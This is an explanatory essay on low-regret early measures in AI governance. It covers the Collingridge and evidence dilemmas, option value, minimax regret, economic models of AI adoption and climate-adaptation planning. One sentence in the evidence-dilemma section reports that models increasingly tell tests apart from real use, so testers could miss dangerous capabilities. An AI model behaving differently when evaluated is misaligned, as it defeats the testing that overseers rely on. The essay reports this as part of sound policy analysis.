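# Low-regret early measures in AI governance: acting before capabilities are known

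## What is a low-regret measure, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In AI governance, a low-regret measure is a step that imposes little burden if AI turns out to be harmless and brings a large benefit if it turns out to be dangerous. One example is a law requiring AI companies to report serious accidents to the government. If no serious accidents happen, the companies lose only a little time on paperwork, but if one does, officials hear about it while they can still act. "Regret" is used here as in decision theory, where it means the difference between the result of a choice and the result that the best available choice would have produced, judged in hindsight.

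A binding limit is a rule that restricts what a developer may train, deploy or release, unlike a rule that only requires disclosure. Examples include a ban on training models above a certain size and a requirement to obtain a licence before releasing a model. Such a rule can prevent harm directly, but if the danger it addresses never existed, it may hold back useful products for years.

Several governments have started with low-regret measures and left most binding limits for later. They are concerned with general-purpose AI, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer, and especially with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI and advocate this approach, observe in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that most of the significant AI safety laws so far consist mainly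 of duties to report or publish. California's SB 53 is one example. The argument for this order starts from a problem much older than AI.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology, but usually one of these conditions is missing. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to decide how to change it. By the time the effects are clear, control has become "costly and slow".

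His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but change is hard. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that one reason is that technologies become interdependent, so changing one means changing many. Change is also politically hard because people and firms come to depend on the technology and defend it.

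Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this, because people make decisions about a young technology under ignorance, meaning that they cannot list everything that might happen, let alone attach probabilities to it. He therefore advised them to choose what they could undo. A decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage before they fix it. He regarded this advice as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. Genus and Stirling (2018) report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that when nobody can know in advance what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people who abandon them lose little.

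He also named the signs that a technology will be hard to steer, including long lead times, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He had nuclear power and the space shuttle in mind, but frontier AI shows at least some of the same signs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and describes data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Some decisions in AI are also nearly impossible to correct. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall them.

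A low-regret measure applies Collingridge's advice to the law as well as to the technology. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes, too, are harder to change than people tend to expect. If a reporting duty proves pointless, the legislature can repeal it and companies stop sending reports. In principle it can repeal a ban just as easily, but that doesn't recover the research lost while the ban was in force.

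Croy's objection to Collingridge is a problem for this whole line of thought. Staying flexible costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and how much to spend depends on how much monitoring the technology will need and how bad the errors will be. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. If prediction is impossible, nobody can tell whether flexibility is worth the cost. Croy therefore gives up the claim of total ignorance, arguing that people can usually predict some things to some degree and should make sure that at least some of the options they pursue are correctable.

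Calling a measure "low-regret" is itself a forecast that its cost will stay small and that the information it produces will turn out to matter. This is far easier to predict than what AI will be able to do in 2030, but the forecast can still be wrong.

Genus and Stirling object instead that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but never explained how to decide who they are or how they would prevail against powerful interests. They also see a tension between his small, correctable steps and problems that call for urgent, large-scale action, such as climate change. For AI, the worry about urgency is more serious, because a series of careful steps may come too late if capabilities jump.

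*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on environmental and safety regulation, argues that the record of the past few decades does not fit the starkest version of the dilemma, in which control always fails. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road and later cleaned them up. Civil aviation became extremely safe even though nobody could calculate all its risks in advance, because engineers and operators built redundant safeguards into a fairly standardised system. However, the article lists AI among the hard cases. The name covers so many different activities that a rule aimed at "AI" can easily catch too much or too little.

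### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem they call the "evidence dilemma". General-purpose AI changes quickly, they write, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", but those who wait for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable. The report is the second edition of a scientific assessment that governments launched at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and it makes no policy recommendations.

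The wording has changed a little since the first edition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting might leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes that version at length, so the idea had reached state policy advice by the middle of 2025. The 2026 edition treats early mistakes as more serious, since they may do harm and become entrenched. In describing the danger of waiting, its definition replaces "impossible" with "vulnerable".

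That change makes the evidence dilemma even less like Collingridge's, which is about losing control because, by the time people learn what is wrong with a technology, it is too embedded to change easily. The evidence dilemma is about acting on thin evidence. A government could have complete legal power over every AI company in the country and still not know which rule to write. Better evidence would help that government, but it wouldn't help one that knows what to do and can no longer do it. A strategy of early measures has to deal with both problems, so it needs some measures that produce evidence and others that keep the government able to act on it.

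The evidence is thin partly for scientific reasons. Researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards. Bengio and colleagues note that it has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. Time and research may improve all this. But developers also hold much of the evidence themselves, and waiting does not bring it out. They know what went wrong during development and how a model performed in internal tests, and they often have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) conclude in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments wanting evidence-based policy should first make rules that help people find and study the risks.

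The speed of AI development makes matters worse. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology's tendency to change faster than law can adapt. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some current rules, for instance, identify risky models by the amount of computing used to train them. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by using extra computing while the model works on an answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

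### How uncertain are AI's future capabilities?

AI progress is very uncertain, even over a few years. Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for 2030 and treat all of them as plausible. In the slowest, progress stalls. AI systems can quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they are unreliable assistants that need detailed instructions and checking. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad strategic goals on its own. A single set of binding limits is unlikely to suit both of these scenarios.

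Forecasters disagree about the pace as well. In one pilot study, they estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with unusual skill at prediction. The pace depends largely on whether AI begins to speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues write that if each advance helps to produce the next, decades of progress could happen in years.

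Measured trends still leave a wide range of possible future capabilities. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, report that AI agents could complete software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes about 80% of the time, and that this task length had been doubling every seven months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, put the doubling time for the 80% measure at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Starting from 30 minutes, two years of growth would bring the task length to about five and a half hours at the slower rate and about 26 hours, or more than three working days, at the faster rate.

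Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. Experts in a Forecasting Research Institute study gave even odds that AI would score 75% on the undergraduate-level problems of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Mathematics suits AI unusually well, and a benchmark score is weak evidence of how a system will perform in an office or a power station. Still, a legislature that had planned around the experts' median forecast would have been wrong by years.

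### The main kinds of early measure

Most early measures are of a few kinds:

- A reporting duty obliges a company to give information to a government body, usually in confidence.
- A transparency duty obliges a company to publish information, so that outside researchers can examine it too.
- A registry is a government list of models or developers, with set facts about each.
- Incident reporting obliges companies to tell a government body when something has gone seriously wrong.
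- Whistleblower protection stops a company from punishing employees who warn officials of a danger.
- Evaluation capacity is the staff, tools and access with which a government can test models itself.
- A standby power is a legal power that the legislature grants in advance and the government uses only if a stated emergency occurs.
- A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.
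- A review clause obliges a body to reassess a rule at set times, without ending it.

Disclosure rules mostly address the shortage of evidence. Evaluation capacity does too, and it gives the government people who know what to do with the results. Standby powers address the loss of control, and sunset and review clauses keep the rules correctable.

The line between low-regret measures and binding limits is not always clear. Winter and Bullock concede that a duty to admit auditors burdens companies more than a duty to report or publish. They also favour "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. An if-then rule that restricts releases places little burden on companies until its condition is met, after which it is a binding limit like any other.

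The word "cheap" also needs qualifying. Winter and Bullock discuss a reporting rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden, and estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Their estimate leaves out the work needed to produce the email, which was to cover internal safety tests and the security of model weights, though leading developers already do much of that work. The public would pay more than the companies, because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on their own readiness. They want to limit the burden on innovation rather than public spending, so a finance ministry might not consider their approach low-regret.

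### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Two older doctrines give simpler answers. Under permissionless innovation, which the libertarian writer Adam Thierer has defended for AI, developers may build what they like while the government enforces existing law and helps industry agree on voluntary standards. Under the strict form of the precautionary principle, the government prohibits anything that might endanger public safety until the developer proves it safe. A licensing system like the American one for new medicines would work roughly this way. Milder forms exist, such as the EU's, under which regulators weigh the drawbacks of regulating against those of failing to regulate.

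Each doctrine depends on a guess about what AI will become. Permissionless innovation works well if AI remains an ordinary technology, but as Winter and Bullock point out, hardly anyone would extend it to nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might have military uses of similar importance. Strict precaution makes sense if the dangers outweigh the benefits, but it ignores the harm that regulation can do. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear energy, where they think heavy rules kept out clean power and so caused many deaths from air pollution. Governments could instead try to predict the dangers and write detailed rules in advance, but they think governments have a terrible record at this. For example, the US Congress passed an act on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once.

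Winter and Bullock's proposal, "radical optionality", is to avoid overregulation for now and build up the government's ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Someone who favours precaution could reply that disclosure stops nothing by itself, since a company can describe a dangerous model accurately and release it the same afternoon. One of Winter and Bullock's own examples supports this objection. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and they think a company could probably have released a similar model to the public, without warning, and broken no law. They conclude that whistleblowers need better protection, but someone who favours licensing would see the same facts as a reason to require licences. Winter and Bullock argue on political grounds that even people who want a treaty against frontier development should support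 the lighter measures in the meantime, because such a treaty has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

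## When does it pay to learn first and limit later?

Winter and Bullock base their case for "radical optionality" on four premises. First, there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Second, it is deeply uncertain what such systems will be able to do and how best to govern them. Third, a technology with large military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Fourth, governments need years to build the institutions that could provide that oversight. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should make sure they can decide well whenever a decision becomes necessary, rather than try to foresee exactly how AI will develop. In a shorter article for *AI Frontiers*, Bullock (2026) weakens the first premise to "some possibility" in the next 15 years or so and still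 calls the argument "overwhelmingly strong".

The premises support preparing early better than they support delaying restrictions. If it takes years to hire experts and set up secure channels for information, a government that may need them should start early. But a government could accept all four premises, build up its capacity and restrict frontier development in the meantime. To argue against restrictions, Winter and Bullock have to add that early rules for poorly understood technologies tend to work badly and are then hard to change. Their strategy also works only if the danger becomes apparent before it causes harm.

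### Objections from both sides

People who distrust government object that a state with more capacity to regulate will use it too soon. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern and admit they cannot rule out abuse. They answer that most of their proposals help officials learn and give them little new power to command, and that elected bodies should supervise the agencies. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could turn these against its opponents. Their example is the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, where the government appears to them to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation.

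Some critics would leave the job to private regulators. Winter and Bullock reply that the best-known proposals of this kind still need a competent public office to oversee those regulators, and that an industry group has no legal authority over a company that stops cooperating. Others worry that although an agency can revise rules faster than a legislature can, the public has less say in them. Winter and Bullock accept this tension between speed and democratic control, but think an unprepared government is more likely to end up doing something far less democratic, such as rushing to build advanced AI itself in a closed military project.

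People who fear AI more than they fear government object instead that a small chance of an infinite loss, such as human extinction, seems to outweigh any finite benefit, so the government should restrict AI now. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it settles whether to restrict AI, because restrictions in democracies may not reduce the danger if authoritarian states keep developing it, and powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Bullock concedes that someone confident that strict rules would do more good than harm can reasonably ask for them.

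Winter and Bullock's answer to both camps depends on their claim that the measures would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies. They point out that none of the companies covered by the proposed federal reporting rule objected to the idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often. This is weak evidence about cost because it comes from a handful of the richest developers. Winter and Bullock also admit that badly designed reporting duties could be onerous enough to harm innovation. They offer no measured compliance costs, so their claim is only a plausible judgement about well-designed rules.

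Winter and Bullock are much less worried about public money. They write that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the expense many times over. The same reasoning could justify a burdensome limit on developers that had a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe. They avoid this conclusion by treating lost innovation as the only downside that matters, because they think the benefits of transformative AI may be as large as the dangers.

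### Option value under irreversibility

In environmental economics, Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, showed that the prospect of learning more adds value to a choice that can still be changed. Economists call this extra value "quasi-option value", or often just "option value", and the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

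Suppose a government can dam a wild valley now or decide next year. The dam would yield 10 in its first year and 60 afterwards. If left alone, the valley is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and the government will know which by next year. Building now yields 70, while preserving the valley forever yields 50 on average. Waiting yields 80 on average (half of 100 plus half of 60), because the government can keep the valley if it proves valuable and build the dam if it doesn't.

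If the government waited but ignored the news, it would build the dam next year and get 60. The option value is 80 minus 60, or 20. In general, it is the average of the best result in each case minus the best average result from a single choice for all cases. This value comes entirely from being able to act on what one learns, not from a dislike of risk, so it disappears if nothing new arrives or if the government would do the same thing whatever it learned.

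In AI governance, option value can favour either early limits or waiting to learn more. Nobody can undo the spread of a dangerous model's weights across the internet or deaths caused by AI. A temporary limit preserves the choice, because the government can lift it if the danger proves imaginary. Environmentalists use the same argument against building a dam.

However, regulation can also have irreversible effects, because repeal does not bring back the research that a ban prevented or the money that companies spent on complying. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) weighs the sunk costs of an environmental regulation against the lasting benefit of the damage it avoids. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became US law in 2023 and infer that Congress would be unlikely to undo a broad law stopping the states from regulating AI.

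The same figure also counts against waiting, because a Congress that rarely repeals laws rarely passes them either. Postponing limits preserves an option only if the government can actually impose them later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies deciding when to adopt AI, draws on earlier work by Adner and Levinthal to make a similar point: a series of decisions counts as a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful choice still to make. Critics who accuse disclosure laws of delaying binding limits are in effect denying that the government will have a real chance to impose those limits later.

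*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also distinguishes waiting from running a pilot. A company that waits sees the technology improve but learns nothing about using it in its own organisation, while one that runs a pilot learns how to use it, at limited cost, before committing. A reporting duty resembles a pilot, because officials who handle reports now should be better at judging reports that signal danger later. Winter and Bullock's fourth premise, that capacity takes years to build, is therefore an argument against both doing nothing and rushing into strict rules.

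The case for learning first also depends on whether evidence will arrive before the danger. A climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares cutting emissions now with waiting for a better estimate of how much the planet will warm. Waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly. Early action becomes more valuable if they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. For AI, the comparison is between how fast capabilities grow and how fast governments can work out what those capabilities mean and respond.

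### A worked example

An invented example shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that a new generation of AI has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one will cause 100 units of harm unless the government limits it. The government can impose limits now, which cost 30 units and prevent the harm. It can do nothing, which has an expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. Or it can start with a reporting duty and impose limits only if the reports suggest danger.

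The reporting duty itself costs 1. If the AI is dangerous, officials notice in time with chance x and impose a limit that costs 20. This is cheaper than limiting now because the limit starts later and officials know better what to aim at. If they fail to notice, the full harm follows. If the AI is harmless, officials raise a false alarm 10% of the time and impose an unnecessary limit, which also costs 20. The expected cost has three parts:

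- The duty costs 1 in every case.
- False alarms cost 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6.
- Danger costs 0.2 × [20x + 100(1 − x)] = 20 − 16x.

The total cost of reporting is 22.6 − 16x, where x is the probability that officials catch the danger. If x is 0.6, the total is 13, which is less than the cost of either doing nothing or limiting now. If x is below about 0.16, reporting is worse than doing nothing, because the paperwork and false alarms cost more than the rare successes save.

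Here x is the probability that someone detects the danger and reports it, officials understand the report, and the government puts a limit into force before the harm occurs. A law can produce thousands of accurate reports and still have a very low x if nobody can act on them.

The result depends less on some of the other numbers than on x. At x = 0.6, reporting remains the cheapest choice for any probability of danger between 0.06 and 0.54, so the government does not need a precise forecast. Reporting would still beat doing nothing if the duty cost almost 8 instead of 1. Winter and Bullock's case could therefore survive even if their claim that the burden is negligible were wrong by a wide margin, but it would fail if x were low.

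However, the better choice depends heavily on the size of the harm, H. At x = 0.6, reporting misses the danger in 40% of dangerous cases, so its expected cost is 5 + 0.08H. Limits now always cost 30, so they are the better choice once H exceeds 312.5. That threshold falls to about 187 at x = 0.3 and rises to 1,190 at x = 0.9. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival should want limits now unless detection is almost perfect.

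Winter and Bullock's reply about authoritarian states weakens this conclusion but doesn't overturn it. If limits, whether early or late, prevented the harm only 60% of the time (x = 0.6) because developers elsewhere carried on, the threshold would rise from 312.5 to about 521. A large enough harm would still justify acting at once, provided the limits had some chance of working and did not cause losses on the same scale.

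The example also assumes that an unnecessary early limit costs the full 30. If the government could recognise that AI was harmless and lift the limit before its cost reached 8.75, limiting first would cost less than reporting, with x still at 0.6. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how hard early rules are to repeal.

### Regret as a formal measure

Calculating a policy's expected cost requires a probability that AI is dangerous, and nobody has a reliable one. Governments can compare policies without that probability by using regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best choice in hindsight. A cautious government can calculate each policy's regret if AI is harmless and if it is dangerous, then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret.

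The table gives the costs in the example at H = 100 and x = 0.6. The reporting figures are averages over whether officials notice the danger and whether they raise a false alarm.

| Policy | Cost if AI is harmless | Cost if AI is dangerous | Expected cost | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Reporting first | 3 | 53 | 13 | 23 |

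If AI is harmless, doing nothing is best, and imposing limits now has a regret of 30. If AI is dangerous, imposing limits now is best at 30, so doing nothing has a regret of 70 and reporting has a regret of 23. Reporting is a low-regret measure here in the formal sense that it has the smallest maximum regret.

This result is more fragile than the one for expected cost. Reporting has the smallest maximum regret only if x is above about 0.51, but it has the lowest expected cost once x is above about 0.16. The calculation also drops the probability of danger but keeps x, as though the government knew how reliable its own detection was. If the case in which the danger goes unnoticed is considered separately, reporting costs 101 in that case and limits now would have cost 30, so the regret is 71. Limits now have a maximum regret of 30 even when every case is considered separately, which makes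 them the minimax-regret choice.

A government that wanted only to minimize the worst possible cost would also choose limits now, since they never cost more than 30. So whether a measure is "low-regret" depends on how confident the government is that it will notice trouble and act.

### Economic models of AI regulation

The example takes x as given and omits the source of the evidence. Economists have modelled this more carefully, and their conclusions differ mainly because they assume different ways of learning.

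*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy where each sector can use an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it causes harm in every sector using it, and some of those sectors can no longer switch back. The harm grows with the technology's capability. Society learns by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes one look less likely. The speed of learning does not depend on how many sectors use the technology.

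A planner who wants the best result for society should let a sector adopt the new technology when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

This is their condition for a technology that is equally well suited to every sector. N and O are the sector's annual output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, where δ is the harm as a multiple of the new technology's output and ρ is the planner's discount rate.

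In the paper's numerical example, society initially believes there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the harm would be one to five times a sector's output. The initial value of μλη is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005. Even the least harmful sector should not switch until the new technology produces about 25% more than the old one. That requirement falls as years pass without a disaster, because society's estimate of the risk drops to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

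Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. The better technology should spread more slowly because its greater capability makes a disaster worse, and because a short delay gives up little compared with the huge future benefits that a disaster could destroy. The underlying formula implies that the faster-growing technology should start spreading sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but take longer to reach the most dangerous sectors. If the harms are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

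These timescales are illustrations and shouldn't guide legislation. In the model, the two technologies start out equally productive, so delaying adoption loses no output at first. The growth figures describe a useful technology, not one that transforms society within a decade. Acemoglu and Lensman call the paper a first attempt and warn that its conclusions depend on its assumptions. They also acknowledge that early use might produce knowledge, and that faster adoption could be right if regulation prevented misuse.

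Acemoglu and Lensman are less cautious about binding limits than Winter and Bullock. Companies bear only part of the harm they cause, so they adopt the technology too quickly. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm that companies ignore would correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of every sector. If it cannot set separate taxes, it can temporarily ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors and leave the others free. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some such ban always improves on leaving companies alone. But these limits apply to where people use AI and would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model.

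Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different conclusion because he makes a different assumption about how society learns. In his model, society can discover harm only by using AI, so it learns nothing by waiting to adopt it. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

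Suppose AI's benefit is 1 per period, its harm, if it is harmful, is 3, and the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm, μ, is below one third. If society can reverse adoption, full adoption yields 1 − 3μ in the first period and 0.9(1 − μ) in the second, because the planner drops AI if it proves harmful. The total is positive for any μ below about 0.49, so adopting AI can be worthwhile even when the immediate expected harm exceeds the benefit. If society cannot reverse adoption, full adoption is best only when μ is at most about 0.21. Above that, partial adoption is better, until the risk is too high for any adoption.

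This disagreement is older than modern AI. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. With AI, researchers can discover some dangerous capabilities by testing a model before release, but effects on schools or elections may appear only after many people use it. Reporting duties help in both cases, because a government learns little from use if the companies that see the harm don't report it. Gans's result also depends on being able to stop, so it gives little support for releasing model weights that nobody can recall.

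Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning through use and over time. They recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a company can scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. They assume that scaling is irreversible, that the company knows at least as much as the regulator, and that it cares less about the harms than society does or gains more from success. If such a company still scales more slowly than the cap allows, it has reason to be cautious, and its caution benefits society too.

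They prove that the right cap gives the best possible guarantee against the worst case, whatever the company privately learns. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this cap is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later without having committed to it in advance. This matters for any plan to impose limits later, because companies may doubt that the government will follow through.

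An adaptive speed limit is binding from the start, although it may be loose enough to restrict nobody at first. How well it works depends on what the regulator knows, so better reporting would improve it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They also write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, and that AI may still be some way from needing any policy action.

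These models mainly deal with learning whether AI is dangerous, by waiting, by using it, or both. Researchers can also use the time to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government can promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit how far development falls behind schedule. The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

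His numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements, not estimates from data. At full speed, the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The final model is about 57 times too dangerous for the cap. At the assumed pace of safety research, a lab that devoted all its computing power to safety would need at least 17.2 months to close that gap. If the government allows a year's delay, the lab has 30 months, so it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

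Gan studies a policy in which the lab does safety research first and then follows its original development path. Because computing power keeps growing, a lab that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety or customers. In one version, the risk falls to 8% even if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. Customers then lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the version with the smallest loss to customers delays development by 7.5 months and reduces that value by 4.1%.

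Under Gan's policy, learning first means holding back development, whereas a reporting duty lets development continue. But his cap also requires outside assessors to measure the monthly risk of catastrophe, so a government would need much better evaluation capacity before it could enforce the cap than it would need to collect reports. Rules on how a lab divides its computing power would be easier to check, but the risk would then vary with how productive safety research is, which is unknown.

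## Can planning methods from climate adaptation be used for AI?

Waiting to learn more helps only if the government acts on what it learns before the harm occurs. Flood planners have the same difficulty, because a sea wall takes years to build and lasts for decades, and nobody knows how high the sea will be in 2100. Some now decide in advance what to measure, what reading will trigger action, and what that action will be.

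### No-regret and low-regret options

The terms "no-regret" and "low-regret" are common in climate adaptation, the work of preparing for a changed climate. ClimateXChange's *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*, a brief for the Scottish Government, defines a no-regret action as one that is cost-effective today and in a range of future climates, without hard trade-offs against other policy goals. For example, a water company that repairs leaking pipes saves water now and will cope better with drought. A low-regret action costs relatively little and brings relatively large benefits in the climates that scientists predict. The examples in ClimateXChange (2023) include door guards and non-return valves on sewer pipes. A householder who buys these and never has a flood has wasted only a little money.

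A no-regret action pays for itself even if the climate stays as it is, while a low-regret action may not. Usage varies, though, and *Adaptation in the UK* calls an option "no-regrets" if it makes sense under any future climate, even if it is expensive or takes money from something better. On that definition, the hard cases are usually urgent, inflexible decisions about long-lived assets, where the money spent can't be recovered.

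A reporting duty for AI companies is low-regret in the ClimateXChange sense. Fixing security flaws in public computer systems comes closer to no-regret, because human attackers exploit those flaws too. UKCIP's *Identifying adaptation options* (2007), guidance from a British climate programme, separates "building adaptive capacity", which includes research and monitoring, from "delivering adaptation actions". Most early AI measures build capacity, so they need a plan for later actions.

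### Dynamic adaptive policy pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a ten-step method for writing an adaptive plan and applies it to the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods.

Planners first set numerical targets. For the lake, the targets were no floods for a hundred years and a water shortage no more than about once a decade. They then imagine several futures in which the policy stays the same, and look for the point at which it misses its targets. In the Dutch scenarios, the sea rose by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the population of 16 million fell to 12 million or grew to 24 million.

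Next, the planners list possible measures and estimate when each will stop working. Haasnoot and colleagues call this the "adaptation tipping point" or "sell-by date". The date differs between scenarios and only has to be roughly right. They judged that the existing policy would last about 30 years and that small improvements would add ten. Raising the lake level by 10 centimetres would suffice until 2050 or 2060 without new infrastructure. Raising it by 1.1 metres would work beyond 2100, but at high cost and with damage to wildlife.

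The planners then join the measures into pathways, in which a new measure takes over when the previous one reaches its sell-by date. They draw the pathways like a metro map, with interchanges where the government can switch between them. Haasnoot and colleagues rule out starting with the largest works, because the country may never need them and could still build them later. This argument fails if the works can't actually be built later, and the same applies to postponing limits on AI.

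People with different values will prefer different routes across the map. Haasnoot and colleagues drew separate routes for people who favour government control, environmental protection or free markets. All three groups could accept more efficient water use as a first step.

Finally, the planners choose signposts and triggers. A signpost is a quantity they monitor, and a trigger is the value at which they start a prepared action. If the next measure takes years to build, the trigger has to be reached well before the sell-by date. Until the trigger is reached, the government protects its later options. Around the IJsselmeer, it could restrict building on land that would be needed if the lake level rose, and pay for research into crops that tolerate salt or drought.

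There is little evidence that the method leads to better decisions. Haasnoot and colleagues call the lake exercise illustrative, and they relied partly on expert judgement because nobody had a fast enough computer model. Newer results suggested that the existing policy might last 50 years instead of 30. Haasnoot and colleagues also cite an older warning that the outcome of a single plan cannot prove a planning method, since there is no rival plan to compare it with.

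### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan of this kind for the Thames in 2012. The agency's ten-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), reports that the defences protect 1.42 million people. The most important defence is the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates in east London that close against storm tides.

Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the thresholds before which the work must be finished. Two of them use the water level that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, measured in metres above the national reference level:

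- The agency must raise the defences downstream of the Barrier before this level exceeds 5.24 metres at Southend-on-Sea.
- It must upgrade or replace the Barrier before the level there exceeds 6.5 metres.
- It must raise the defences upstream before the Barrier has to close 50 times a year on average, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance.

The planners set a decision date by projecting when the water will reach a threshold and subtracting the years needed for planning and construction. A diagram in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows the decision being made even earlier, to allow for error in the projection. In the 2012 plan, this produced deadlines of 2040 for the downstream defences, 2065 for the upstream ones and 2070 for the Barrier.

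The agency monitors ten indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. Tide gauges at Southend show that the sea rose about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 onwards. The agency now plans for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, which averages over 10 millimetres a year, nearly three times the recent rate. So even here the decision dates depend on a forecast that the rise will speed up, as well as on measurements.

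The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the first full revision moved the deadline for the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050. The revision also moved the date for choosing a successor to the Barrier from 2050 to 2040, but the new arrangement still had to be working by 2070. The agency found that the downstream works would need 10 to 15 years of planning instead of five. It proposed changing when the defences should reach their required height, but not the height itself.

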